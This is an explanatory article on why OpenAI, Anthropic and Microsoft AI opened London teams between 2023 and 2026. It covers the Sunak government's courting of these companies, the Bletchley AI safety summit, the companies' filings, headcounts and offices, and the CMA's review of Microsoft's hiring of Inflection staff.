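# US AI labs open offices in London, 2023 to 2024

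## Why London, and how the British government courted AI companies in 2023

Between spring 2023 and April 2024, the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set up artificial intelligence teams in London. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Microsoft's team was part of a newly formed AI division. Google DeepMind, another frontier lab, already had its headquarters in the city. Over the same months, the British government, led by the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak, was courting investment from AI companies and trying to make Britain the place where governments met to discuss the dangers of the companies' products.

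### The people already there

London's main attraction was its researchers. Demis Hassabis, a Londoner, co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google kept the company in London after buying it in 2014. On 20 April 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) announced that Google was merging DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research team, under Hassabis. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, Brain had its headquarters in the United States and had been DeepMind's rival within Google, and Hassabis was advising the British government on AI. He now directed much of Google's most advanced AI research from the merged unit's headquarters at King's Cross in London.

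Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped to organise Sunak's AI summit, told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the companies able to train models at the largest scale were all "based in the US, in London or in China" (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). London was on that list because of one company, but that company employed many specialists whom newcomers could hire, and universities added to the pool every year. Imperial College and University College London are in the city, and Oxford and Cambridge are about an hour away by train. Sunak's government had created none of these advantages, all of which would have attracted an American lab looking for a second base.

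### Downing Street, May 2023

The government's campaign became public on 24 May 2023, when Sunak and Chloe Smith, then the technology secretary, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to their joint statement, which the UK government published as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The three executives agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government AI team with an initial £100 million. Sunak presented Britain's approach to regulation as deliberately "agile".

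The government set out this approach in a white paper, a formal statement of policy. Ministers proposed that existing regulators, such as those for data protection, medicines and competition, apply "flexible, context-specific principles" in their own fields (quoted in The Next Web, 2023). They proposed no general AI law or AI regulator. Meanwhile, the European Union was writing its AI Act, a binding law with duties that depend on how risky a system is.

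On the day of the Downing Street meeting, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that the company could "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the Act (Perrigo 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*). Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that the rules were not up for negotiation, according to the German broadcaster DW, and Altman backed away from the threat within days. OpenAI was worried about EU regulation while Sunak was making his pitch, though the timing does not show that Downing Street offered it softer treatment. When OpenAI later announced its London office, The Decoder described the location as in Europe, but not the EU (*OpenAI opens first international office in London*).

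### The summit announcement and Palantir

Two weeks later Sunak flew to Washington to see President Biden, and on 7 June his office announced that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety. In the press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, officials also argued that leaving the EU let Britain act "more quickly and agilely". They advertised the £100 million Taskforce and a commitment to spend £900 million on computing power, announced new scholarships for study in Britain and America, and listed OpenAI's and Anthropic's new London offices as evidence that companies were expanding in the country.

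The release announcing the summit also announced that Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments, armed forces and businesses, would make Britain its European headquarters for AI development. Palantir does not train frontier models and had no obvious part in a plan for testing them. In a long quotation in the release, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, called London "a magnet for the best software engineering talent in the world". *Palantir Technologies to put European AI base in UK for favorable regulation* (Hersey, 2023) reported that he gave a different reason a day later, when he praised Britain's pragmatic attitude to data protection and its reliance on existing rules.

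It is hard to say how much Palantir had promised. The company already had about 850 people in Britain, roughly a quarter of its workforce, and nobody outside it yet knew where the new hub would be or how many people it would employ, according to the Estates Gazette's *Palantir picks London for AI HQ*. The announcement is better evidence of how the government worked than of new jobs. Ministers were presenting safety diplomacy and investment promotion as one story, in which a company's choice of Britain confirmed that Britain was the right host.

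The British government continued to court AI companies after Sunak left office. In September 2025 a Labour government announced a defence agreement with Palantir in *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*, and tied it to a technology deal that President Trump and the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had just signed. This time the agreement came with figures, which The Independent reported in *US firm's £1.5bn investment a major boost to UK defence sector* as £1.5 billion of investment and 350 jobs.

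### London Tech Week, June 2023

Sunak made his fullest pitch to founders and investors on 12 June, in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023). He said the most important reason to choose Britain was its leadership, because they could trust the people in charge to understand what they were trying to do. He also offered a tax system that favoured investment and a visa system for international talent that he called one of the most competitive in the world, and he promised easier stock-market listings. His main example was Google DeepMind, but he exaggerated when he said that Google had brought together its "entire AI division" there, since only the Brain team had joined from Google Research.

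Sunak then said that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other government and that the three frontier labs had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models. He wanted the country to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. In *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023), Alliance News interpreted this as a bid to host a future global regulator.

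Two days later the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Members had added transparency and safety provisions for foundation models, the general-purpose systems that frontier labs build, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. Sunak had made a speech and issued an invitation, but the EU had a draft law and a very large market in which to enforce it. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, later judged that Britain's alternative would have less practical influence now that the country was outside the larger trading bloc.

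### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. About 150 representatives attended, by the UK government's count. Twenty-eight governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on what frontier AI is and why it might be dangerous. They also backed a scientific report on the risks, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. South Korea and France agreed to hold the next summits.

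The organisers kept the first day broad and split the second into two sessions. Ministers from all 28 countries, including China, met under Michelle Donelan, who had returned as technology secretary. Sunak chaired a smaller session for the G7 countries, a few close partners and nine AI developers. There the companies agreed that governments could test their next models before release. Sunak had a new body ready to do the testing, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which grew out of the Taskforce. *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) described the details as light.

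Outside observers disagreed about the summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American foreign-policy institute whose staff were invited, said it "beat the odds on several fronts" and called it a diplomatic breakthrough. One academic quoted in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* argued, in effect, that agreeing AI is risky was no progress, and that Britain should first regulate AI within its own borders.

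### What the companies were offered and what they got

AI companies had access to ministers. The heads of three companies met the prime minister in May 2023, and from September his representatives held talks with frontier labs about the summit, according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

The £100 million was also real, and officials told MPs in November that funding would continue at that level to the end of the decade. The money went to a public team rather than to the companies. That team tested the companies' models and hired from the same small pool of researchers, so the funding was at best a mixed attraction for a lab choosing a city.

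There is less evidence on visas. In June Sunak described a visa system that the government was still improving. In November Donelan told the UK Parliament that a £118 million package for AI skills included "a new visa scheme", but she did not say how many people it would admit (*Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

The promise ministers kept most fully was not to rush to regulate AI. Sunak made that promise a week before the Bletchley summit, saying of innovation that "we will always have a presumption to encourage it, not stifle it", in a speech that Computer Weekly covered in *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*. The King's Speech that November, which sets out the laws a government plans to pass, contained no AI bill, although the Commons committee had recommended a narrow one. Ministers had also expected to place a legal duty on regulators to take account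 of the white paper's principles, but they held back. Donelan told Parliament that the government did not want to "rush to legislate and get this wrong".

The claim to be the geographical home of AI safety regulation was not borne out. No global regulator came to London, and Clifford told the committee that the Bletchley testing agreement was not a law and that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". In February 2025 Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit, the successor to its own, citing national security and "global governance". *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), from the fact-checking charity Full Fact, criticised that decision. As late as September 2026 the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, used the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) to ask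 the AI minister whether voluntary commitments from frontier companies were still enough.

The government was promoting Britain as both a lightly regulated country and the home of AI regulation, and the two claims were in tension from the start. It responded by treating AI regulation and AI safety as separate subjects. Clifford said that Britain and the EU had chosen different paths on broad regulation, but he saw "tight alignment" between them on safety. Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared beside him, would not say that the EU's draft had deficiencies. The distinction is coherent as long as someone can test frontier models effectively without legal powers to demand access to them. Greg Clark, who then chaired the committee, listed the detailed duties that the White House had just proposed for American government agencies and suggested to Mian that Britain was already behind, but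 Mian disagreed.

### The quarrel over who was in the room

Rachel Coldicutt, whose organisation Promising Trouble works on technology and society, pointed out in *AI Safety is a Social Problem* (2023) that the government's June press release had quoted "five corporates and not a single voice from academic or civil society". Apart from Sunak, the release quoted only people from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir, Microsoft and Faculty, a British AI company that worked with OpenAI. Coldicutt expected the summit to have more to do with geopolitics and attracting big business than with the details of governing technology.

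By the end of October, more than 100 organisations and individuals had signed an open letter to Sunak calling the summit a "missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress, Britain's main union federation, helped to coordinate the letter, and Amnesty International signed it. According to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), the signatories objected that the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules for those systems, and that talk of remote catastrophe was drawing attention away from existing harms, such as dismissal by algorithm or unfair profiling for a loan. Founders and investors told The Next Web, for *Bedazzled by big tech, the UK's AI summit is overlooking big issues* (2023), that the organisers had shut out start-ups in favour of the largest technology companies.

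Clifford answered some of this before the event. He expected about 100 guests, split roughly evenly between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society, and he argued that a meeting about frontier risk needed to include the companies creating that risk. Tech Monitor reported that he denied the point was to let large firms "pull up the drawbridge". He said developers of potentially dangerous systems should face more scrutiny, while companies with a narrower focus should be free to innovate. Officials also pointed to 24 preparatory events with partners such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, described in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023).

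The UK government's official guest list, *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023), partly supports both sides. It names 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 companies and industry groups. The AI Now Institute and Mozilla are among both the guests and the signatories of the protest letter. But the list includes no trade unions, and many of the 46 are universities or specialist AI institutes, which do not speak for the workers and communities the letter described.

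Amba Kak of AI Now, one of the critics admitted to the summit, warned government leaders and AI executives on the second day against "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors" (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, 2023). Other civil society guests called for regulation of established harms, including those from software that sets workers' pay, in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023).

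Mian told MPs afterwards that the supposed split between present harms and future dangers had been "massively oversold". Clifford backed him, citing a summit session in which government researchers had shown a model giving less ambitious advice when the questioner seemed to be working class. That is a fair reply to the charge that the summit ignored bias, but it does less to answer the charge about influence, which counting guests or topics cannot settle. Participants in the government's preparatory meetings had raised the same worry, that Britain might become a place of "regulatory capture" favouring large, often foreign, companies.

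The question has persisted because of Clifford's later career. By September 2026 he had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah told the minister that this was a clear conflict of interest. The appointment came almost three years after Bletchley and is not evidence that Anthropic or anyone else dictated the summit's agenda.

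## OpenAI and Anthropic arrive in London

On 28 June 2023, a little over two weeks after Sunak's speech at London Tech Week, OpenAI (2023) announced that it would open an office in London, its first outside the United States. Diane Yoon, the company's vice-president of people, said it wanted to build teams there in research, engineering and "Go-to-Market functions", meaning sales and customer support. The London staff would also work with "local communities and policy makers".

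OpenAI's main reason was talent. Yoon praised the city's "exceptional talent pool", and Altman saw a chance to hire well and to "drive innovation in AGI development and policy". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. OpenAI gave no address, number of jobs or sum of money. Neither executive mentioned the Taskforce, the coming summit or Britain's approach to regulation. This is only weak evidence that policy didn't matter, since a company that wanted to keep its distance from EU law probably wouldn't say so in a press release. But the company chose to talk about London's researchers, who were there before Sunak took office.

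OpenAI still needed a base inside the EU after opening in London. Its European headquarters are in Dublin, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026), and Anthropic has an office there too. The AI Act covers companies that sell in the EU wherever their engineers work, so having a London office did not exempt either company.

### Anthropic's quieter arrival

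The British government announced Anthropic's arrival in its press release of 7 June 2023 about the summit. Anthropic does not seem to have made its own announcement. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, contributed a statement to the release, in which he commended Sunak for bringing the world together to discuss AI safety but did not mention an office.

Almost two years later, Anthropic appointed Guillaume Princen, who had built up the European business of the payments company Stripe, to run its operations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It referred at the time to its "existing Dublin and London offices" and planned more than 100 new jobs in sales, engineering, research and business operations, most of them in those two cities. UKTN's *Anthropic expands London team in European push* (2025) called this a hiring spree. Princen said the new staff would support a growing number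 of European customers, a more commercial purpose than the talk of safety in June 2023 might have suggested.

### The conflict over dates

The government said on 7 June that OpenAI and Anthropic had opened London offices "last month", meaning May, when the Downing Street meeting took place. Three weeks later, OpenAI presented its London office as a new announcement. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "opened" means something different in each.

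The government's date may be unreliable. In the same sentence, the UK government also mentioned OpenAI's choice of Faculty as its technical integration partner and the expansion of Google DeepMind under Hassabis. Google had announced the merger behind that expansion on 20 April, so at least one item on the list did not belong to May. Officials were probably listing recent good news without being precise about dates. However, OpenAI's announcement page includes a photograph described as showing two people at the company's London office, so OpenAI may well have had desks in the city before the announcement.

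Both companies had created British subsidiaries months before May. OpenAI incorporated OpenAI UK Ltd on 21 September 2022, according to Companies House, the public register of companies. OpenAI's *UK Tax Strategy* (2025) gives the same date. This was before Sunak became prime minister on 25 October and before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. Anthropic incorporated Anthropic Limited on 19 January 2023, according to Companies House, four months before Amodei went to Downing Street.

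Incorporation creates a legal entity that can employ people, sign contracts and pay British tax. It is quick and cheap. A new company need not have employees or an office, and nobody has to work at its registered address. OpenAI first registered its company at a suite in St James's Square, then moved the registration to a suite at 50 Broadway in Westminster in October 2023. Its staff later worked about two miles away, near King's Cross. The other early filings look routine. OpenAI issued shares in October 2022, and the following February it moved the end of its first accounting period from September to December 2023.

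The incorporations show that each company was preparing to hire or do business in Britain before its chief executive met Sunak. OpenAI began preparing under Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss. The Downing Street meeting therefore came too late to explain why either company set up in the country, but it could have affected how quickly they hired or how heavily OpenAI publicized the opening.

### How many people they employed

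The first offices were small. City AM, a London business newspaper, reported the staff numbers for 2023 and 2024 from the companies' filed accounts in *OpenAI* and *Anthropic*, both published in 2025. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) gives OpenAI's number for 2025. The companies gave the April 2026 numbers themselves when they announced larger offices.

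| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| To December 2023 | 19 (average over 15 months) | 6 (average) |
| 2024 | 55 (average) | 43 (average) |
| July 2025 | about 100 | – |
| 2025 | 110 (average) | – |
| April 2026 | about 200 in London | more than 200 in London |

British accounts give headcount as an average over the period, which understates the year-end size of a fast-growing company. One that grew steadily from 100 people to 200 over a year would report 150. This helps explain how OpenAI could average 110 employees in 2025 and have about 200 people in London in April 2026. The rows also cover slightly different groups, since the accounts include everyone the British subsidiary employed, while the 2026 figures include people based in London.

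OpenAI's first average headcount bears on the dispute over dates. If the company had employed nobody in Britain until July 2023, after the announcement, it would have needed about 48 employees on average from July to December to average 19 over the 15 months. That would be a very fast start, followed by surprisingly slow growth in 2024, when the average was only 55. It is more likely that OpenAI had some British employees before it announced the office. This calculation assumes that OpenAI's accountants averaged over all 15 months, including any in which the company had no staff.

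An average of six employees in 2023 suggests that Anthropic had only a small presence in London. In 2024, after the Bletchley summit, its average headcount rose about sevenfold, while OpenAI's roughly tripled. The summit may have helped, but both companies were expanding rapidly, and the accounts don't show how much of the growth came from a welcoming government and how much from having more money and customers.

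### What the London staff did

OpenAI's British subsidiary develops "UK-based commercial capabilities" for the group and carries out research and development, for which it charges the parent company, according to its accounts as reported by Ingham. Because turnover includes those charges, it is a poor measure of what British customers spend. The subsidiary's turnover rose from £79.2 million in 2024 to £293 million in 2025, while its administrative expenses rose from £64.6 million to £264.1 million. One would expect turnover a little above costs at a subsidiary whose parent pays it to do work. Anthropic's British accounts have a similar pattern, with a pre-tax profit of £2.6 million on turnover of £29.5 million in 2024.

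The subsidiary reported research and development costs of £48.2 million in 2024 and £117.8 million in 2025, equal to about three quarters of its administrative expenses in the first year and less than half in the second. Commercial work may have grown faster than research, although share awards made up much of the 2025 bill and could have distorted the comparison.

Few public details exist about what OpenAI's first London researchers worked on. The clearest account dates from 26 February 2026, when the company said it would make London its largest research hub outside San Francisco. It then had about 30 researchers in the city. Tech.eu reported that they had contributed to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and to GPT-5.2, one of its general-purpose models. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said London staff would now "own key components" of the company's frontier research. This would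 include work on model safety, according to ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’*. OpenAI did not say how many of the 30 worked on safety or how many more researchers it would hire.

"Largest research hub outside the US" compares London only with OpenAI's other foreign offices. Google DeepMind employed about 2,000 people in Britain at the time, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. That total includes non-researchers, so the gap between the two research teams is smaller than it looks, but it is still very large. Nearly three years after announcing an office that would advance its "leading-edge research", OpenAI had a London research team about the size of a university department's. Researchers made up perhaps one in seven of its London staff, though engineers also do technical work and companies distinguish between the two jobs differently.

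Anthropic's early London office also combined technical and commercial staff. When the company announced its European expansion in April 2025, it planned to hire salespeople and business staff as well as researchers and engineers in London and Dublin. The office it described as focused on research was a small new one in Zurich, led by the AI scientist Neil Houlsby. That August, Anthropic strengthened the London office's technical side by hiring the three founders and most of the engineers and researchers of Humanloop, a start-up in the city whose software let businesses test and compare language models. According to City AM, Anthropic said the team's experience would help with AI safety and with its tools for developers.

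### OpenAI's permanent office

On 13 April 2026 OpenAI said it had secured its first permanent office in London, with room for 544 people. The office is in two buildings, Jahn Court and the Brassworks, in Regent Quarter beside King's Cross station. OpenAI already had roughly 200 people in the city, working in research, engineering, customer support, policy and sales, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*.

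OpenAI leased the office in 2026 but had not moved in by that autumn, although some coverage suggested it was already open. The Decoder's headline was *OpenAI opens London office with room for over 500 employees*, but the article reports only that the company had signed a lease. Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised OpenAI on the deal, wrote in May that the space "will accommodate" OpenAI's teams. In September the opening was still due in early 2027, according to Norman (2026) in *OpenAI alum moves into ChatGPT maker's old office in UK push*.

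Several of OpenAI's London offices have been called its first. OpenAI announced its first international office, in London, in June 2023. Norman uses the same description for the space OpenAI occupied in 2024 at 221 Pentonville Road, a building run by the serviced-office company Fora. Regent Quarter is the first London space that OpenAI has leased for itself, which is why Osborne Clarke called it the company's first "dedicated" office in the city. So OpenAI made no long commitment to a building during its first few years in London, and it could have left fairly cheaply.

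The law firm Osborne Clarke gave the size of the new office as 88,500 square feet. CoStar News, which covers commercial property, put it at about 77,000, but The Decoder's figure of roughly 8,200 square metres is close to Osborne Clarke's.

The week before it announced the lease, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its main data centre project in Britain. The Decoder attributed the decision to high energy costs and regulatory hurdles, and said that talks with OpenAI's partner Nscale were continuing. The lease, by contrast, committed OpenAI to more than doubling the number of people it could house in the country. Electricity prices matter far more to a data centre than to an office of researchers. The contrast fits the view that London's attraction was its workforce, and that official enthusiasm had limited effect where costs were too high.

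### Anthropic's new headquarters and the campaign to attract it

Anthropic announced its move three days after OpenAI. It had about 200 people at 107 Cheapside, in the City of London, and had chosen a building near Euston with room for about 800. CoStar News' *British Land and RLAM sign AI pioneer Anthropic* (2026) identified the building as 1 Triton Square and put the space at 158,000 square feet, which it thought was substantially more than 800 people would need. At the density OpenAI planned for King's Cross, the space would hold about 970. British Land (2026), which co-owns the building, named Anthropic among the occupiers in May.

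Meta, the owner of Facebook, had leased the building but never moved in, and in 2023 it paid £149 million to give up the lease. British Land surprised investors with the deal in September, less than two months before the Bletchley summit. Meta gave up the office while ministers were presenting the arrival of American AI companies as proof of Britain's appeal.

By 2026 British officials had a new reason to pursue Anthropic, which was fighting the Trump administration in court after refusing to let the US government use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. They pushed to attract the company after the dispute arose, according to City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub*. When Anthropic confirmed its new London office, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called it "a vote of confidence in British expertise and vision".

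The order of events suggests that the campaign may have helped, but does not prove it. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in northern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, gave the idea some support when she said that Britain had "institutions that understand what's at stake with AI safety". Anthropic also said it would work more closely with the AI Security Institute, as AISI was by then called. Anthropic was at odds with the US government, so it had good reason to value a friendly government elsewhere.

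Yet Anthropic would probably have needed a larger office anyway. The Cheapside building holds about 200 people, according to the property news site Bisnow, and Anthropic already had more than that in London. White began her statement by saying that European businesses were choosing Claude and that the company was "scaling to match". She told Bloomberg that British chief executives had been contacting Anthropic that week about its newest models. The company was also preparing to give British banks access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws. OpenAI had just signed for a large office about a mile away, even though officials had not made the same effort to attract it. Officials may have influenced how much space Anthropic took, or how publicly it tied the move to Britain, but the evidence that they caused the expansion is much weaker.

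## Microsoft AI's London hub

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Microsoft had offices across Britain long before the AI boom. It found the leader of its London AI team by hiring almost all the staff of Inflection, an American start-up. Britain's competition regulator was already asking about the hiring when Microsoft announced the team on 7 April 2024.

### Microsoft hires Inflection's staff

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, started Inflection in March 2022 with the AI researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. The company trained its own language models, and in May 2023 it released Pi, a free chatbot designed as a friendly companion and coach. Microsoft invested in Inflection and gave it a line of credit. Pi was about as capable as many of its rivals, but few people used it.

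On 19 March 2024 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told employees that Suleyman and Simonyan were joining the company. In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, Nadella (2024) wrote that he wanted "world-class AI products, like Copilot", the company's AI assistant. Microsoft put Suleyman in charge of a new organisation, Microsoft AI, which would work on Copilot and the company's other consumer AI products and research. Simonyan became its chief scientist.

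Nadella understated the move when he said that "several members of the Inflection team" were coming too. *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind's co-founder* (Bass, 2024) reported that Microsoft was hiring most of the staff. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, later concluded that it had hired almost all of them.

Microsoft did not buy Inflection itself. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) sets out what the two companies agreed instead:

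- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees, and the vast majority moved.
- It paid for a licence to use Inflection's intellectual property. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could sell the same rights to others.
- It paid for a waiver, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring.
- It enlarged Inflection's line of credit and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money.
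- It agreed that some of the people it had hired would give Inflection engineering support for a transitional period.

The CMA removed the payment amounts from the published decision, but press reports put them at about $650 million. Inflection kept Pi, appointed a new chief executive the same day and turned to selling AI to businesses.

### Was it a merger?

The CMA was asking Microsoft for information by 22 March, three days after Nadella's memo. It opened a formal inquiry on 16 July, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024).

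British law lets the CMA review a deal when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct and the deal is large enough. An enterprise in this sense is a set of business activities and need not be a whole company. The UK Supreme Court has distinguished an enterprise from "bare assets", which a company could have acquired separately by buying equipment or recruiting staff on the open market. The CMA therefore had to decide whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have through ordinary recruitment, and whether the extra benefit came from the staff and technology having already worked together at Inflection.

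Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. It said Inflection's employees had resigned individually and accepted individual offers, with no minimum number required to accept. Microsoft had bought the licence so that the people it hired could use their knowledge without risking a lawsuit. They now worked on Copilot, while Inflection still owned Pi and controlled its own future. In late August Inflection announced that it would limit free use of Pi while it developed its business products, and Microsoft cited this as further evidence that Inflection controlled what happened to Pi.

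The CMA disagreed. It considered the development team the core of any business that makes language models or chatbots, because AI technology goes out of date quickly unless skilled people keep developing it. In its view, a team with the right knowledge could be an enterprise even without other assets, and the licence strengthened the case. The group Microsoft had gained had established projects and ways of working, and could move to Microsoft's products immediately. The waiver also fits the CMA's interpretation, since a company that recruits people one at a time does not normally pay their former employer's shareholders.

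The deal met the size test because Microsoft and Inflection together had more than a quarter of British visits to chatbot websites, of which the deal added at most five percentage points. The CMA counted ChatGPT's visits as Microsoft's because it considered that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI's policy through its 2019 investment.

The CMA decided that the hiring was a merger it could review, and cleared it on 4 September without a longer investigation. Pi had a very small share of users and had struggled to keep them. Its emphasis on emotional intelligence was unusual, but competitors could copy such features if customers came to value them. Inflection's business products were at an early stage, and none of the potential customers the CMA consulted had found anything that made its models more attractive than established alternatives.

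Microsoft could therefore keep the team. Other companies had more reason for concern. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI's Partnership a Merger* that the CMA could now investigate similar deals that stopped short of a formal acquisition. The review also complicates the picture of a British state eager to please AI companies, since an independent regulator was extending its scrutiny to one of the industry's favourite ways of acquiring talent.

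### The April announcement

Suleyman announced the London hub on Microsoft's blog 19 days after Nadella announced Microsoft AI. He said the team would advance "state-of-the-art language models" and their supporting infrastructure, build tools for foundation models, and work with Microsoft's other AI teams and with partners, including OpenAI. OpenAI was by then recruiting for its own London office, so it was also competing with Microsoft for staff.

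Jordan Hoffmann, who had moved to Microsoft from Inflection, would lead the hub. He had joined DeepMind as a research scientist in 2020, according to the technology news site OODA Loop. He was best known as lead author on a 2022 DeepMind paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Many developers had been building ever larger models without enough training data. The paper found that developers with more computing power should increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion. His team demonstrated this with Chinchilla, which outperformed DeepMind's own Gopher at a quarter of the size, using the same amount of training compute.

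This experience was useful to Microsoft, which had relied heavily on OpenAI's models for its products and wanted to train large models of its own. Dividing computing power badly can waste much of the money spent on a training run.

The hub would be based at Microsoft's existing office in Paddington, west London, where Hoffmann would join Microsoft AI staff. Suleyman said that job advertisements would follow in the coming weeks and months. He promised a "significant, long-term investment" but gave no sum, headcount or hiring target. Computing's *Microsoft announces new London AI hub* noted that Microsoft had not said how many jobs it would create.

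Company accounts are less useful here than for OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft employs people in Britain to sell software, run cloud services and do many other things, so one could learn little about a research team in one office from a company-wide total.

### Talent and "safety-first"

Suleyman gave Britain's "enormous pool of AI talent and expertise" as a reason for the decision. The circumstances support this, as Hoffmann had worked in London for DeepMind and Microsoft AI already had people at Paddington. Suleyman was also born and raised in London. Microsoft announced the hub so soon after the Inflection deal that it may have been giving a name and a leader to a group it had just acquired, before recruiting more people.

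His other reason was that Britain was advancing AI responsibly and with a "safety-first commitment". He said the decision to open the hub reflected this ambition. But he assigned the team to build models and the systems and tools that model-builders need. He announced no safety research and did not mention the Bletchley summit or AISI, which was then five months old.

The London team may have done safety work that Suleyman did not list, since tools for foundation models can include ways of testing them, and people who train models make many choices that affect how safely those models behave. Even so, the duties he listed would suit a model-building team in any city. In his full sentence, the purpose of the safety-first commitment was to "drive investment, innovation and economic growth". Sunak's ministers had been linking safety to investment in a similar way since the previous summer.

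Microsoft had reasons to praise Britain whatever it thought of the country's safety policy. The CMA was examining its partnership with OpenAI and the Inflection hiring, and the company had recently promised to spend heavily in the country. Suleyman's praise is weak evidence that the safety policy influenced the decision, though it may have done so. The argument that Microsoft chose London for its talent rests on where the people already were.

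### The £2.5 billion and the 20,000 chips

Suleyman also mentioned the £2.5 billion investment in Britain that Microsoft had announced in late 2023. According to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Microsoft announces new AI hub in central London*, the company planned to spend the money over three years on AI infrastructure and on training British workers. It also promised that by 2026 it would bring to the country 20,000 advanced GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models.

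Microsoft made this £2.5 billion promise before Microsoft AI or the London hub existed, and months before it hired Suleyman or Hoffmann. Suleyman wrote that the hub "builds off" the investment, while Computing described the hub as part of it. Including the £2.5 billion in an estimate of what Britain gained in April 2024 would count an earlier promise as new money. The hub was a research team in an existing office, which costs far less than data centres full of chips. Suleyman also did not say that the London researchers would have the 20,000 chips for their own work.

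In September 2025, Microsoft promised a much larger sum, $30 billion over four years. That year it also agreed to lease computing capacity at a data centre that the Nvidia-backed company Nscale planned to build in Loughton, north-east of London. By October 2026 Microsoft had pulled out of the Loughton deal, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). The withdrawal is not evidence that Microsoft broke its 2023 promise, because the Loughton agreement came two years later. As with OpenAI's Stargate UK, the setback affected a data centre, not a research office.

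### The hub since 2024

Hoffmann was still running the hub in September 2024, when Jackson reported on the end of the CMA inquiry. It is unclear who leads it now, how many people work there or whether they do any safety research. More information is available about Microsoft AI as a whole, but the division works in several places, so its achievements cannot simply be credited to London.

The division continued to recruit from Suleyman's old company. In February 2025, Dyos (2025) reported that Microsoft had hired scientists from Google DeepMind, including Marco Tagliasacchi, Zalán Borsos and Matthias Minderer. Google DeepMind has researchers in several countries, so these hires alone do not show that the Paddington team was growing.

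In August 2025 Microsoft AI released MAI-Voice-1, which generates speech, and MAI-1-preview, a language model trained in-house. Suleyman had given the London hub the task of building language models 16 months earlier, but it is uncertain how much its staff contributed to either release.

Microsoft has since changed how it organises this work. Constantin (2026) reported in *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* that by June 2026 Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, was running Copilot and merging its consumer and business teams. Microsoft had created Suleyman's division largely to develop consumer Copilot. By August, Ali Farhadi was leading a Superintelligence team building Microsoft's own frontier models. He told Foley (2026) in *Microsoft 2.5* that the long-term mission was "self-sufficiency", a considerable change from April 2024, when Suleyman had presented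 OpenAI as a partner in the London hub's work.

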